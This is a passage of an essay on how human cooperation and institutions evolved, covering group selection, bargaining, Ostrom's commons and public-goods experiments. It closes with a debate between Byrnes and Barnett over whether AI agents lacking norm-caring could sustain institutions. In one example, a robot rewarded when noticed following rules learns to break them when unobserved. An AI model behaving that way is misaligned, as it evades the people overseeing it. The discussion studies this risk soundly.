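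But the groups that differed most in culture also lived farthest apart. The correlation between F_ST and distance was 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate, even though distance had no significant effect of its own in the statistical model. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms were less closely tied to distance, with a correlation of 0.63, and yet predicted cooperation best. This reduces the doubt about distance but doesn't remove it. The participants were also judging stories rather than giving up their own cattle.

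The Rendille were an exception. They more often approved of helping the Samburu than of helping another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to other Rendille. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out these norms by deliberation. So at least one of the norms in the study seems to have come from people who understood their own interests.

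### Competing firms

Firms compete without violence, and researchers can observe what happens when that competition increases. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) examined whether it makes people more trusting. Trust was higher among people whose firms faced more competition. It also rose in states where competition increased, and among workers who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, trust rose when people were placed in groups that had to compete with other groups.

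The results for workers who changed industries are especially useful because they compare the same people over time. They suggest that adults can pick up a more cooperative outlook at work within a few years, so it can't be wholly innate or fixed in childhood. But the study doesn't show less cooperative firms going bankrupt and more cooperative ones replacing them, which would be the most direct evidence of selection.

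Cooperation in laboratory contests also has a simpler explanation, which is that competition between groups can make contributing the selfish choice. Suppose that in the four-player public-goods game, a group gets nothing from its project unless it contributes at least as much as a rival group. If everyone in both groups contributes all 20 tokens, each player ends with 32. A player who instead keeps their tokens makes their group lose and ends with 20, rather than the 44 they would get without the rival group. Puurtinen and Mappes (2009), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, found that competition between groups greatly increased contributions even though the groups changed every round. They attributed this to competition aligning individual and group interests.

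Such a contest changes people's current incentives, whereas cultural group selection changes which norms they have learned, and those norms should last after the contest ends. Higher trust in surveys is somewhat better evidence of learning than higher contributions are, but neither shows how long the effect lasts.

### War and the growth of states

The longest record comes from Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists code the features of past societies. In 2022 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 17 possible causes of social complexity, a measure that combines features such as a society's size, hierarchy and specialisation of government. They tested more than 100,000 combinations. In the model that fitted best, the main causes were more productive farming and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

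This is what we would expect if states grew by destroying or absorbing their less organised neighbours in war. But people in a large state may cooperate only because they are forced to. A ruler with cavalry can conquer farmers, tax them and use the proceeds to conquer more, and the databank would record a rise in complexity just as it would if they had cooperated willingly. The analysis therefore suggests that war helped spread institutions that could field armies, but those institutions may not have made most of their subjects better off.

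Gaps in the historical record are another difficulty. In 2021 researchers from the same project retracted a paper about when societies came to believe in moralising gods, after critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing evidence as evidence that a society had no such belief.

### Kin selection under another name?

The biologists Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner objected in 2011 that group selection only restates kin selection, the theory that helping evolves when it benefits those who share the helper's genes. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. The condition F_ST > c/b is the same inequality with F_ST in place of r.

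They are right for additive projects like the one in the two villages. Beheim and Bell trace the F_ST condition to Hamilton, and Handley and Mathew note that F_ST and relatedness are approximately equal in large groups. Biologists still dispute whether the two methods always give the same answer when the value of helping depends on what others do.

But the equivalence covers only how to count the effects, not what brought contributors together. Brothers resemble each other because they have the same parents, while two unrelated Turkana may follow the same norm because they grew up among people who enforced it. Both cases satisfy the same inequality, but only a theory that includes culture explains why cooperation extends to a million people who are not close relatives.

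West and his co-authors also complained that supporters of group selection call behaviour altruistic when it benefits the helper in the long run. The two sides disagree less on this than it seems, because Handley and Mathew state that cultural group selection doesn't require altruism. For example, a Turkana warrior who fears a beating from men of his own age group has a selfish reason not to run away.

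### Is it selection at all?

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in a 2012 essay. Natural selection, strictly speaking, works on things that copy themselves, with random errors, over many generations, and success means leaving more copies. A conquering empire usually grows larger instead of leaving many small empires that resemble it, and its laws change because people redesign them, not through random copying errors. Pinker concluded that calling this process selection adds nothing to ordinary history except a misleading comparison with biology.

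Richerson and colleagues reply that selection between groups needs only that their differences persist, pass from one generation to the next and affect which groups succeed. One study they cite, of 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies, found that family and kinship customs tended to follow a society's linguistic ancestry, as they would if people inherited them from their ancestors. In the Austronesian-speaking societies of the Pacific and South-East Asia, political complexity seems to have risen in small steps. Richerson and colleagues accept that such patterns show only inheritance, and that competition between groups needs separate evidence.

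Their reply works for customs that nobody designed. Richerson and Henrich observe that few people in societies with monogamous marriage know what it does for the society as a whole, and that they don't prefer it for that reason. Pinker's objection is stronger when people adopt a rule for effects they foresee. Competition may still decide whether the rule lasts, but foresight explains why it is useful. How much group selection explains therefore depends on how well people understood their own institutions, which probably varied a good deal between institutions.

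### Generosity to strangers

People often help strangers they will never meet again, and supporters of cultural group selection think it produced this behavior. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed another explanation in 2011. They argued that our ancestors could rarely be sure they would never see someone again, and that wrongly assuming so could lose them a valuable partner.

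The earlier exchange of favours shows why. Helping takes 1 from the giver today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a partner who returns favours from tomorrow is worth 9. A selfish person should therefore help whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in nine. Someone who follows this rule will help many people they never see again, but will still do better than someone who helps only when sure of a return. In a modern city or an anonymous experiment, where the chance is close to zero, the same psychology leads people to help even though they are unlikely to get anything back.

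Supporters of cultural group selection question whether ancestral life was so intimate. Richerson and colleagues cite a study of 32 present-day foraging societies, which found that people living in the same band were mostly not close relatives and often dealt with members of other bands. Handley and Mathew add that if familiarity drove cooperation, distance should have predicted their participants' answers better than culture did. That argument depends on how well they could separate the effects of distance and culture.

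The misfire theory explains fairly well why people help strangers. It explains less well why the rules about whom to help differ so much from place to place, or why people who have never met enforce the same rules. Both theories could be true. An old habit may lead people to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, while learned norms direct that habit towards some strangers and away from others.

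### What would the adaptation be?

If competition between groups has left people with a group-level adaptation, it could be an institution, a norm or an innate disposition.

If competition between groups favors an institution, such as the Turkana practice of fining and beating cowards, group members may obey it for entirely selfish reasons. The competition explains why the group has this rule instead of a useless one, but each warrior follows it to avoid punishment. A selfish newcomer would do the same, as long as others could punish the newcomer effectively.

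A learned norm, such as leaving the cattle of fellow Turkana alone, exists in people's expectations of one another and passes from adults to children. Some people may follow it only to avoid trouble, while others may have internalised it and leave the cattle alone even when nobody is near. A newcomer would have to learn the norm, and might learn what it requires without coming to care about it.

The third possibility is an innate readiness to learn and internalise whatever norms are local, which Chudek and Henrich call a norm psychology. According to Richerson and colleagues, it evolved after norms did. Groups that enforced norms punished misfits, refused to marry them or neglected the misfits' children, so genes that made people quicker to fit in became more common. They point out that culture has changed human genes in other ways. Dairy farming, for instance, spread the ability to digest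 milk as an adult. When they wrote, though, nobody had shown that culture had changed a gene that affects social behaviour.

A readiness to take up norms, if it exists, may have spread because it spared individuals punishment, rather than as a group-level adaptation. Richerson and Henrich suggest other advantages to the individual. Someone who keeps a norm doesn't have to work out the chance of getting caught each time, makes fewer serious mistakes, and resists temptations they would later regret giving in to. Children gain most, since they have to get along in a society before they understand it. Competition between groups might then have shaped the norms that people absorb, while individual advantage made them quick to absorb norms.

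## Institutions made by bargaining among self-interested people

Competition between groups can explain why many societies enforce useful rules, but people may also choose such rules because they expect to gain from them. Farmers who want a flood wall can agree to fine anyone who doesn't help build it, even if no less organised village has failed yet.

Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann call this the institutional path hypothesis. They argue that as societies grew, people stayed largely self-interested in dealing with non-relatives, and kept cooperating because they changed the rules to make cooperation in their interest. Powers and colleagues contrast the Kapauku of New Guinea, who had around 120 rules, with the United States, where 40,000 new laws took effect in 2014 alone.

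### Voting for a fine

On this hypothesis, people first bargain over the rules and then hunt, farm or trade under them. Suppose the four players of the public-goods game meet before they play and agree to hire a guard. Each will pay 2 tokens towards the guard's wages, and the guard will take 15 tokens from anyone who doesn't contribute or doesn't pay the 2. If everyone contributes, each player ends the round with 30 tokens. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute ends with 27. One who refuses to pay the guard saves 2 tokens but loses 15, so selfish players both contribute and pay.

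The players would also vote for the rule. If paying the guard were voluntary, each player would leave it to the others. But the levy binds all four players or none, so no one gives up the chance to cheat unless the others do too. A player's vote matters only if it decides the result, and in that case a yes vote gives each player 30 tokens a round instead of 20.

Rules can also give people the patience and information they need to cooperate through repeated dealing. Powers and colleagues describe villages in the Italian Alps that, between 1200 and 1800, let families buy or sell rights to common land only if a majority of the other villagers agreed. Families who couldn't easily sell up had more reason to care about the village's future. Powers and Lehmann (2016) note in *When is bigger better?* that some groups that share a forest in the Himalayas make cheats apologise in public, so that everyone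 learns who they are.

### From twenty people to a thousand

*The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation* (Powers and Lehmann, 2013) simulates 50 groups whose members can build irrigation together. At first everyone is a loner who takes no part. Mutations then introduce contributors, who each give up 0.1 to produce 0.9, and free-riders, who join but produce nothing. Each member has a preferred split of the produce between fining free-riders and building irrigation, and the group adopts the average. Irrigation allows the group to support more people. Children inherit their parents' behaviour and preferences, and some move to other groups.

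If a group spends 15 percent of its produce on fines, each free-rider loses

0.15 × 0.9 × (number of contributors ÷ number of free-riders)

Contributing is better than free-riding when this loss is more than 0.1, which happens once contributors make up about 43 percent of the members. The threshold is the same for 20 people as for 1,000, because a larger group has more produce to spend on enforcement.

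Group size matters more at the start. A lone contributor's irrigation makes room for fewer than two extra people, which is a noticeable gain in a group of 20 but not in a group of several hundred. Cooperation therefore began reliably only in small groups, and only in those of fewer than 17 people when children scattered at random, so that relatives didn't stay together. Once it had begun, cooperation survived as irrigation let groups grow from 20 people to about 200, or to about 1,000 when Powers and Lehmann raised the limit on what irrigation could support.

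The groups settled on spending 10 to 20 percent of their produce on enforcement, but nobody in the model calculated that share. When Powers and Lehmann put everyone into a single group, preferences drifted at random, because a person who favoured a good rule lived under the same rule as a neighbour who favoured a bad one and did no better. Eventually the fines fell too low and cooperation collapsed. With many groups, those with better rules grew larger and sent out more migrants, who took their preferences with them.

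So the model has no wars, but it still relies on selection between groups. It supports the claim that rules can keep it profitable to contribute as a group grows. It gives less support to the claim that bargaining leads to good rules, and that claim is the main difference between the hypothesis and cultural group selection.

The model also assumes that groups can tell who is free-riding, no matter how large they get. Powers and Lehmann got similar results under a wide range of conditions when they made fines less effective, but they didn't model the monitors.

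### Who does the bargaining?

A levy can pay for a guard, but making the rules is itself a public good. Someone has to call the meeting, work out what fine will deter cheats, and persuade the others, while people who stay at home benefit just as much as those who do this work. In an assembly of a thousand, one vote rarely decides the outcome, so a selfish member has little reason to attend.

One answer is to make sharing this burden a condition of membership. In Powers and Lehmann's main model, everyone who joins gives up the same fixed amount to make the rules, and people who don't join can't use the irrigation. This works only for benefits that a group can withhold from outsiders, which it can't do with the protection of a flood wall. In another version, members can leave rule-making to others. Most do, but the few who take part are enough to maintain the rules. Selection between groups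 again explains why these rule-makers persist, since groups that have some grow larger and send out more migrants.

A fixed burden is unrealistic, though, because larger groups usually take longer to agree. *Playing the political game* (Powers, Perret and Currie, 2023) added discussions to the irrigation model. One member at a time speaks to 30 listeners, who move towards the speaker's opinion, until opinions are close together. The longer the discussion lasts, the less time members have for productive work. Some members can evolve to be more talkative and persuasive than others.

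In these simulations, groups usually evolved a few influential leaders, who shortened the discussions. On average, 91 percent of people cooperated and groups could support 147 members. When Powers and colleagues kept everyone equally influential, only 14 percent cooperated and groups could support 28 members.

The rules leaned towards the leaders' preferences. When agreement was very hard to reach, ordinary members had almost no say, and groups tended to choose fines that were too low to sustain cooperation. When agreement was easy, groups grew large without leaders. Speaking to more people at once also sped up agreement, so writing or well-organised assemblies may reduce the need for leaders.

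### Rules that favour their makers

If people bargain over rules for their own benefit, those with more power should get more of what they want. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that people try to enforce whatever conduct benefits them, and that the resulting rules reflect who is best able to do so. They call this process self-interested enforcement.

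Some of these rules benefit nearly everyone. After a quarrel over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs announced that nobody could borrow a horse without asking, and that they would whip anyone who tried to keep one. Others are more one-sided. One study in Madagascar recorded 39 rules about household authority, most of which governed how wives and children had to treat the father. Children couldn't eat before him or bring a case against him, even if he was wrong. In several societies, food taboos reserve the best food for men or elders.

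Comparisons between similar groups are more informative, because they show whether rules change with the balance of power. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, some networks of villages treated all families as equals, while others ranked them under a chief. In the ranked networks, villagers unrelated to the chief owed him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against people of high rank required more compensation. In the equal networks, headmen received no tribute and compensation didn't depend on rank. On merchant ships, where the law let captains use force, the rules favoured captains. Pirates, who owned their ships jointly and whose captains had no such legal power, had more democratic rules.

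Singh and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their hypothesis, so the cases don't show how often rules fail to reflect who holds power. A survey of nineteen Polynesian societies provides better evidence. It found that the rules passed more food and other resources up to chiefs in societies where chiefs could more easily coerce their people.

The hypothesis also narrows the range of rules that we should expect people to enforce. In the models where punishment can sustain any rule, people punish whether or not they benefit from the rule. If people enforce only rules that benefit them, nobody would support a rule requiring everyone to burn tokens, but at least the chief would support a rule requiring everyone to give their tokens to the chief.

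Richerson and colleagues wrote that they couldn't see how any alternative to cultural group selection would easily explain institutionalised cooperation. Singh and colleagues reply that self-interest can produce rules that benefit the whole group. Powerful people may support such rules when they do better if the group does better. The Inca rulers of Peru demanded labour from their subjects partly for their own benefit, but they also used it to build towns and run a postal service. The Spanish, who had less interest in Peru's long-term prosperity, turned the same system into forced labour in silver and mercury mines. People of roughly equal power may also agree on rules that benefit each of them. During the California gold rush, miners had no working courts, so they voted for rules to protect property and safety, and punished offenders together.

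### Commons run by their users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected the best-known evidence that ordinary people can make their own rules for sharing resources. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that shared fisheries, forests, pastures or irrigation systems.

In the Turkish port of Alanya, about a hundred fishers competed, sometimes violently, for the best places to set their nets. Over about ten years of trial and error, they developed a rota. Each September they drew lots for named sites. Every day until January each boat moved one site to the east, and from then until May it moved one site to the west. This gave everyone a turn at the best places as the fish migrated along the coast.

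The rota needed no paid guards. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there, and would complain if another boat had taken his place, because he would lose the catch. The others had reason to support him, since they wanted their own turns respected. Singh and colleagues recount that the fishers dealt with violators in the coffee house, through social pressure and occasionally threats of violence.

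Where users did need guards, they rewarded them, so the guards didn't have to sacrifice anything for the group. Three Japanese villages hired people to patrol their common land and let them demand money and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. In the Spanish *huertas*, a farmer who served as a monitor kept a third of each fine. Powers and Lehmann add that in the commons Ostrom studied, users could quickly dismiss a monitor who neglected the job.

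Ostrom identified eight design principles that most of the long-lasting commons shared:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also put in more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
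6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger organisations.

Commons that lacked several of these features tended to fail. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, trawlers and other newcomers joined the small-boat fishers, and the groups never agreed on common rules. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers had a workable system for taking turns with large beach nets, but they couldn't stop people from adding nets. Officials didn't enforce the legal limit, and the beach eventually had far too many nets.

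Ostrom drew these principles from a small number of cases, but a 2010 review of 91 later studies largely supported them. The commons she studied were much smaller than a modern economy, with at most about 15,000 users, and most operated under a government. They show that self-interested people can design rules and pay for enforcement, but not that they can do so at every scale or without a state.

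### Virtual villages

*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) tested whether people would establish property without outside enforcement. Participants in a virtual village could specialise and trade, but they could also take one another's goods without penalty.

Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a live demonstration in which students took each other's items while others in a chat room joked, coaxed and scolded to get everyone to play fair. In the experiment, only some groups established property. These groups organised themselves and understood what they could gain from trade. Their members also persuaded one another that everyone would gain by not stealing, and showed by their actions that they meant it. In other sessions people could pay for private protection, which made the results worse on average.

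A follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, had a higher success rate. In five of its six sessions, people developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which partners took goods from each other as a way to trade. Software agents that imitated human behaviour under protected property had failed to predict this because they couldn't invent the convention, although they adopted it once it was available.

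*Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar change in an experiment where people's supplies ran short at different times. Many began by trying to take from others and gradually switched to giving and receiving in turn, although the instructions didn't suggest it.

Trade over longer distances was harder to establish. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson studied three villages that needed a good available only from abroad. People who had already lived under unenforced property rights were less able to specialise and trade with distant partners.

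Kimbrough and colleagues conclude, as Hume did, that property is a convention. But unlike drivers who have settled on one side of the road, these villagers could gain immediately by breaking the convention. The prospect of losing trading partners may have held them back, as in other repeated dealings. The participants had also lived with property all their lives, so we can't tell from the experiments whether agents without that experience would invent it.

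Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that such experience matters. Fabbri et al. (2024) studied a reform that gave villagers in Benin formal rights to their land. When given the chance to take money from an anonymous person in another village, people in reformed villages took roughly 12 percent less than people in villages without the reform. The effect came from people whose land the reform covered and who could reach the courts more easily. Formal rights may therefore strengthen people's respect for property, which those rights also depend on.

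### Bargaining or competition between groups?

The two accounts disagree most about people who act against their own interests. In the stronger versions of cultural group selection, people contribute or punish even when it leaves them worse off, because they copy the majority or someone with prestige. On the institutional path, people benefit from both contributing and punishing. Powers and colleagues therefore suggest examining whether monitors and punishers gain from what they do.

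By that test, the commons cases support the bargaining explanation. The Alanya fishers protected their own catch, and the Spanish monitors earned a share of the fines. The Turkana are a less clear case, because they punish deserters collectively and each person bears little of the burden. Experiments also cast doubt on whether people copy the majority when doing so leaves them worse off. Such copying can't explain how cooperation begins, because cooperation is rare at first and copying the majority works against rare behaviour.

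The accounts also differ about which rules spread. If competition between groups dominates, societies should adopt neighbours' rules that make the whole group more successful, whereas if bargaining dominates, they should adopt rules that benefit the people in charge. Two cases fit bargaining better. Nicholas I of Russia and Francis I of Austria resisted factories and railways that would have enriched their countries, because they feared that workers gathered in cities would organise against them. In the American South, one state after another copied racial segregation laws, which served those in power at the expense of Black citizens.

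Other evidence favours competition between groups. Societies with monogamous marriage seem to have less crime, though few people support monogamy for that reason. Singh and colleagues suggest that monogamy may instead have spread as women and poorer men gained bargaining power, but they don't test this. Turkana norms that encourage raids on other peoples are also hard to explain by bargaining alone. Elders of warring groups elsewhere have negotiated peace treaties, so anyone who explains the norms by bargaining has to say why the Turkana did not make treaties with all their neighbours.

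Both accounts may be right about different stages. In the fourth century BC, the statesman Shang Yang reformed the Chinese state of Qin to weaken its slave-owning aristocracy and strengthen a rising class of landlords. The reforms also let the state mobilise far more of its resources, and Qin later conquered its rivals and unified China. Self-interest explains why Qin adopted the reforms, which then spread through competition between states. Bargaining can also delay selection among states when rulers block useful rules, or speed it up when rulers take so much that their state collapses.

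On either account, cooperation on this scale depends on institutions. Ant colonies can have millions of members because the workers are close relatives, the offspring of one or a few queens. Powers and Lehmann point out that members of large human societies are mostly unrelated and that reciprocity weakens as groups grow, so people need rules that make cooperation benefit each person. Supporters of cultural group selection also regard institutions as essential, but many doubt that institutions can last if everyone who runs them is selfish.

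## Do institutions need people who care about norms?

Institutions rely on people such as judges who keep accurate records and guards who fine their friends as readily as strangers. Good pay may help keep these people honest, but somebody has to check their work, and that person may be selfish too. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that human societies overcome this problem mainly because nearly everyone values norms in themselves. If he is right, and if AI agents don't care about norms, we can infer little from the success of human institutions about whether such agents could sustain them.

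### The argument from intrinsic motives

The argument has five steps:

1. Nearly all people, perhaps 99 percent, follow norms and enforce them even when nobody is watching and it doesn't pay.
2. This motive, more than clever design, keeps most police officers, judges, soldiers and tax officials honest.
3. Agents without the motive would obey only rules that hold against every possible cheat, including the enforcers themselves.
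4. Nobody has such rules or is close to inventing them.
5. Future AI agents will probably lack the motive.

Byrnes supports the second step with questions that people rarely have to ask. Why don't the people with access to weapons set their own taxes to zero? Why doesn't whoever programmed the tax website empty the account and move to Dubai? He thinks the explanation is usually shame rather than rules that make it impossible. Almost everyone in these jobs would be ashamed to do it, and they can find and dismiss the few who wouldn't be.

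The third step requires more than an equilibrium, because five officials who would each lose by stealing alone might all gain by stealing together. Byrnes wants rules that also hold against such groups, however large.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes traces the motive to what he calls Approval Reward. He thinks of the brain as a learning system with built-in rewards, which is why pain feels bad and food feels good when you're hungry. On his account, other people's approval is another such reward. You feel good when someone paying attention to you seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. The reward then spreads to situations where that person is absent and you only imagine what they would think. People therefore take pride in keeping a norm when they are alone, and shun those who break it.

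Ordinary rewards for good behaviour would not have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting her to notice it following the rules, which gives it a reason to break them when she isn't looking. Approval Reward instead responds to a person's thoughts and plans, which nobody can hide from their own brain.

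It also makes patience less important. When an eighteen-year-old takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in fifteen years, Byrnes thinks her main motive is the pride of being on the way there. The same would apply to two traders who exchange favours. If helping brings a trader pride worth p, the discount factor needed for cooperation falls from c/b to (c − p)/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, pride worth 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Pride worth 1 is enough to make the traders help even if they will never meet again.

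The biology behind this is speculative. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a single brain circuit, involving hypothetical cell groups, that makes us feel compassion for people we like, feel spite towards people we hate, and want others to like us. But his argument about institutions depends only on the motive, not the circuit, and other researchers describe something similar. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* sets out the case for a psychological system with which people learn local rules, follow them and punish those who break them.

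### Blockchains and borrowed constitutions

Byrnes gives two examples of institutions that could not rely on the right norms. Decentralised autonomous organisations are groups that write their rules into software on a blockchain, so that members don't have to trust anyone to apply them. He says that in about a decade they have done little of note outside the blockchain and have occasionally suffered catastrophic hacks. The prediction market Polymarket has a related weakness. Software can hold the bets safely, but someone has to decide what happened in the real world, and this has caused trouble.

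His other example is nation-building. Outsiders can give a good constitution to a corrupt country where people don't trust one another, but that won't make it like Switzerland, because its norms have to change too.

Neither example is decisive. Most people who could join a blockchain organisation can also use ordinary firms and courts, so these organisations' poor record may mean only that where trust already exists, relying on it is easier than doing without it. People in the corrupt country presumably want approval as much as the Swiss do, so that desire can't be enough to make officials honest. A selfish official there would also take bribes, since nobody would punish him. We would therefore expect borrowed constitutions to fail there whether or not people care about norms.

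### Barnett's reply

Byrnes had developed this part of his argument in a 2024 online exchange with Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects. Barnett thought people seldom scheme against one another because they seldom gain from it, since societies have developed rules that punish scheming. He thought that when some form of cheating does start to benefit the cheats, others copy them. His example was students who use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. He expected schools to change their rules in response, perhaps by having students work in class under supervision.

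Barnett also argued that culture, more than biology, shapes how people deal with one another. Humans adopted property rights, contract law and banks because they worked, and only later came to feel that honouring a contract was right. On this view, rational AI agents that face the same problems should adopt similar rules, and similar motives for keeping them.

Byrnes answered that culture supplies the norms and an innate drive makes people keep them, whatever they are, so the two explanations are compatible. He said that he never considers theft, so he never works out whether it would be profitable. Few honest people have spent months looking for crimes they could get away with, so most of them have no good basis for saying that such crimes are rare.

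The ChatGPT example fits neither man's view well. If nearly everyone kept norms for their own sake, cheating should not have spread so easily, unless the students' friends didn't mind it. But Barnett's view requires somebody to repair the rules. That task falls to teachers, and a completely selfish teacher might prefer to pass the essays and avoid the extra work.

Psychologists also disagree about how much of the drive is innate. The usual theory is that people inherit mental mechanisms that evolved specifically to handle norms. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the evidence better supports a cultural explanation, which starts from how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. If people learn from one another to care about norms, an AI agent might be able to learn to care too. That would help Barnett's argument, because an agent that keeps its contracts only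 because they are useful has a weaker motive than the one Byrnes describes, and will break a contract as soon as it stops being useful.

### Property among hunter-gatherers

Guive Assadi (2026) argues in *The case for AI property rights* that secure property owes more to people's need to coordinate than to innate human values, a view close to Barnett's. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherer economies as "socially enforced altruism". A successful hunter more or less had to give his meat to the group. The others ridiculed or ostracised skilled hunters who gave too little, and occasionally a gang ambushed and killed one. Property rights vary among hunter-gatherers, but according to Assadi, no group living roughly as our distant ancestors did accepts property rights or inequality as much as all large modern societies do.

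This is good evidence against the idea that humans respect private property by instinct and that AI agents will violate it because they lack that instinct. But Byrnes claims that humans have an instinct for keeping and enforcing whatever the local norms are, not an instinct for property in particular. People who shame a stingy hunter could be acting on that instinct, or equally out of self-interest, since they get to eat the meat. Boehm's work suggests that people learn what counts as property from their culture, but it doesn't settle why they follow those norms.

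### Parking in New York

The dispute conflates three claims. There is good evidence for the first, that norms reduce the resources needed for enforcement. There is much less evidence for the other two, that institutions fail if nobody cares about norms and that AI agents won't care about them.

In the public-goods game, norms could reduce the cost of enforcement. Deterring a selfish player takes a fine of more than 12 tokens. If keeping everything would also make the player feel as bad as losing 9 tokens, a fine of just over 3 is enough, and imposing it costs the punisher about 1 token instead of 4.

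Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied parking violations by United Nations diplomats in New York, who could ignore tickets until late 2002 because they had diplomatic immunity. The city issued the tickets anyway, and in about five years diplomats left more than 150,000 unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets.

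| Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Before the change, 22 of the 149 countries had almost no unpaid tickets, whereas selfish diplomats would all have parked wherever they liked. A few of the 22, such as Turkey, broke the rules often but paid the fines. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally left more tickets unpaid, and going from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets. But Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly good score, and Colombia had almost no unpaid tickets despite a poor one.

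Enforcement had an even larger effect. It cut the average country's unpaid tickets by 98 percent, from about 196 a year to about 4. Kuwaiti diplomats soon had fewer unpaid tickets than Italian diplomats.

Good habits may also have weakened without enforcement. Diplomats left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional rise was steepest among those from less corrupt countries, although they started with few unpaid tickets. But this difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel controlled for fixed differences between individual diplomats.

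Fisman and Miguel found little sign that some diplomats behaved well because they feared trouble at home, though they accept that their evidence isn't conclusive. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories on the subject in eight years, and diplomats who collected tickets early on did not leave New York any sooner.

So norms alone got some diplomats to obey the rules, and a credible penalty worked on nearly all the rest. But Byrnes is mainly concerned with the people who enforce rules, and the diplomats were only subject to them. New York's officers kept writing tickets that they could expect diplomats to ignore, and the data don't show whether they did so from a sense of duty or for their wages.

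### Generosity or confusion?

It is hard to say how many people care about norms for their own sake. Economists have tried to measure a related motive, fairness, by asking players of the public-goods game how much they would contribute for each amount the others might give. Usually about half are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and another 20 to 30 percent are free-riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports 53.6 percent conditional cooperators and 21.4 percent free-riders in one group tested.

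These figures may be weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types among people playing with computers, and found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the players in experiments with computer partners still count as conditional cooperators, even though nobody else can benefit from what they give.

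Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested 616 people in Lausanne with the usual four-player game. When the other three players were computers that chose at random, 82 percent of people still gave something, and the average gift was 8.2 of their 20 tokens. Only 25 percent knew that the most profitable choice in a single round doesn't depend on what the others do.

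The participants also played nine rounds with real people. In groups where players saw only their own earnings after each round, contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of their tokens. In groups where players saw only what their partners had contributed, contributions fell more slowly, from 47 to 29 percent, and not significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing. If players were cutting back because their partners had disappointed them, contributions should have dropped quickly when they could see what their partners gave. Players therefore seem to have given less mainly because they learned that giving lost them money.

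When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54 percent of participants said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves. Another 28 percent said they had wanted equal outcomes, 12 percent the most for the group, and 6 percent to earn more than the others. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) had analyzed the records of 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and reached a similar conclusion about learning.

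Other researchers dispute this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, found that no more than 4 percent of players misunderstood the game after they had to pass a quiz before starting. They suggested that people who give to computers may be following a social norm. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74 percent of players in one of the two experiments still answered the 2016 study's question incorrectly. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. But Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, found that telling players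 which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group had no significant effect on what they gave.

Confusion probably explains a good deal of the giving in these games, though how much is still open. This is less of a problem than it may seem for Byrnes's claim that people want to do what those they admire would approve of. The 20 tokens in Lausanne were worth half a Swiss franc, and students who keep that much in an anonymous experiment may not be breaking any norm. The results weaken the case that people are naturally generous to strangers, but they don't measure how many would take a bribe as judges.

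### Could selfish officials run an institution?

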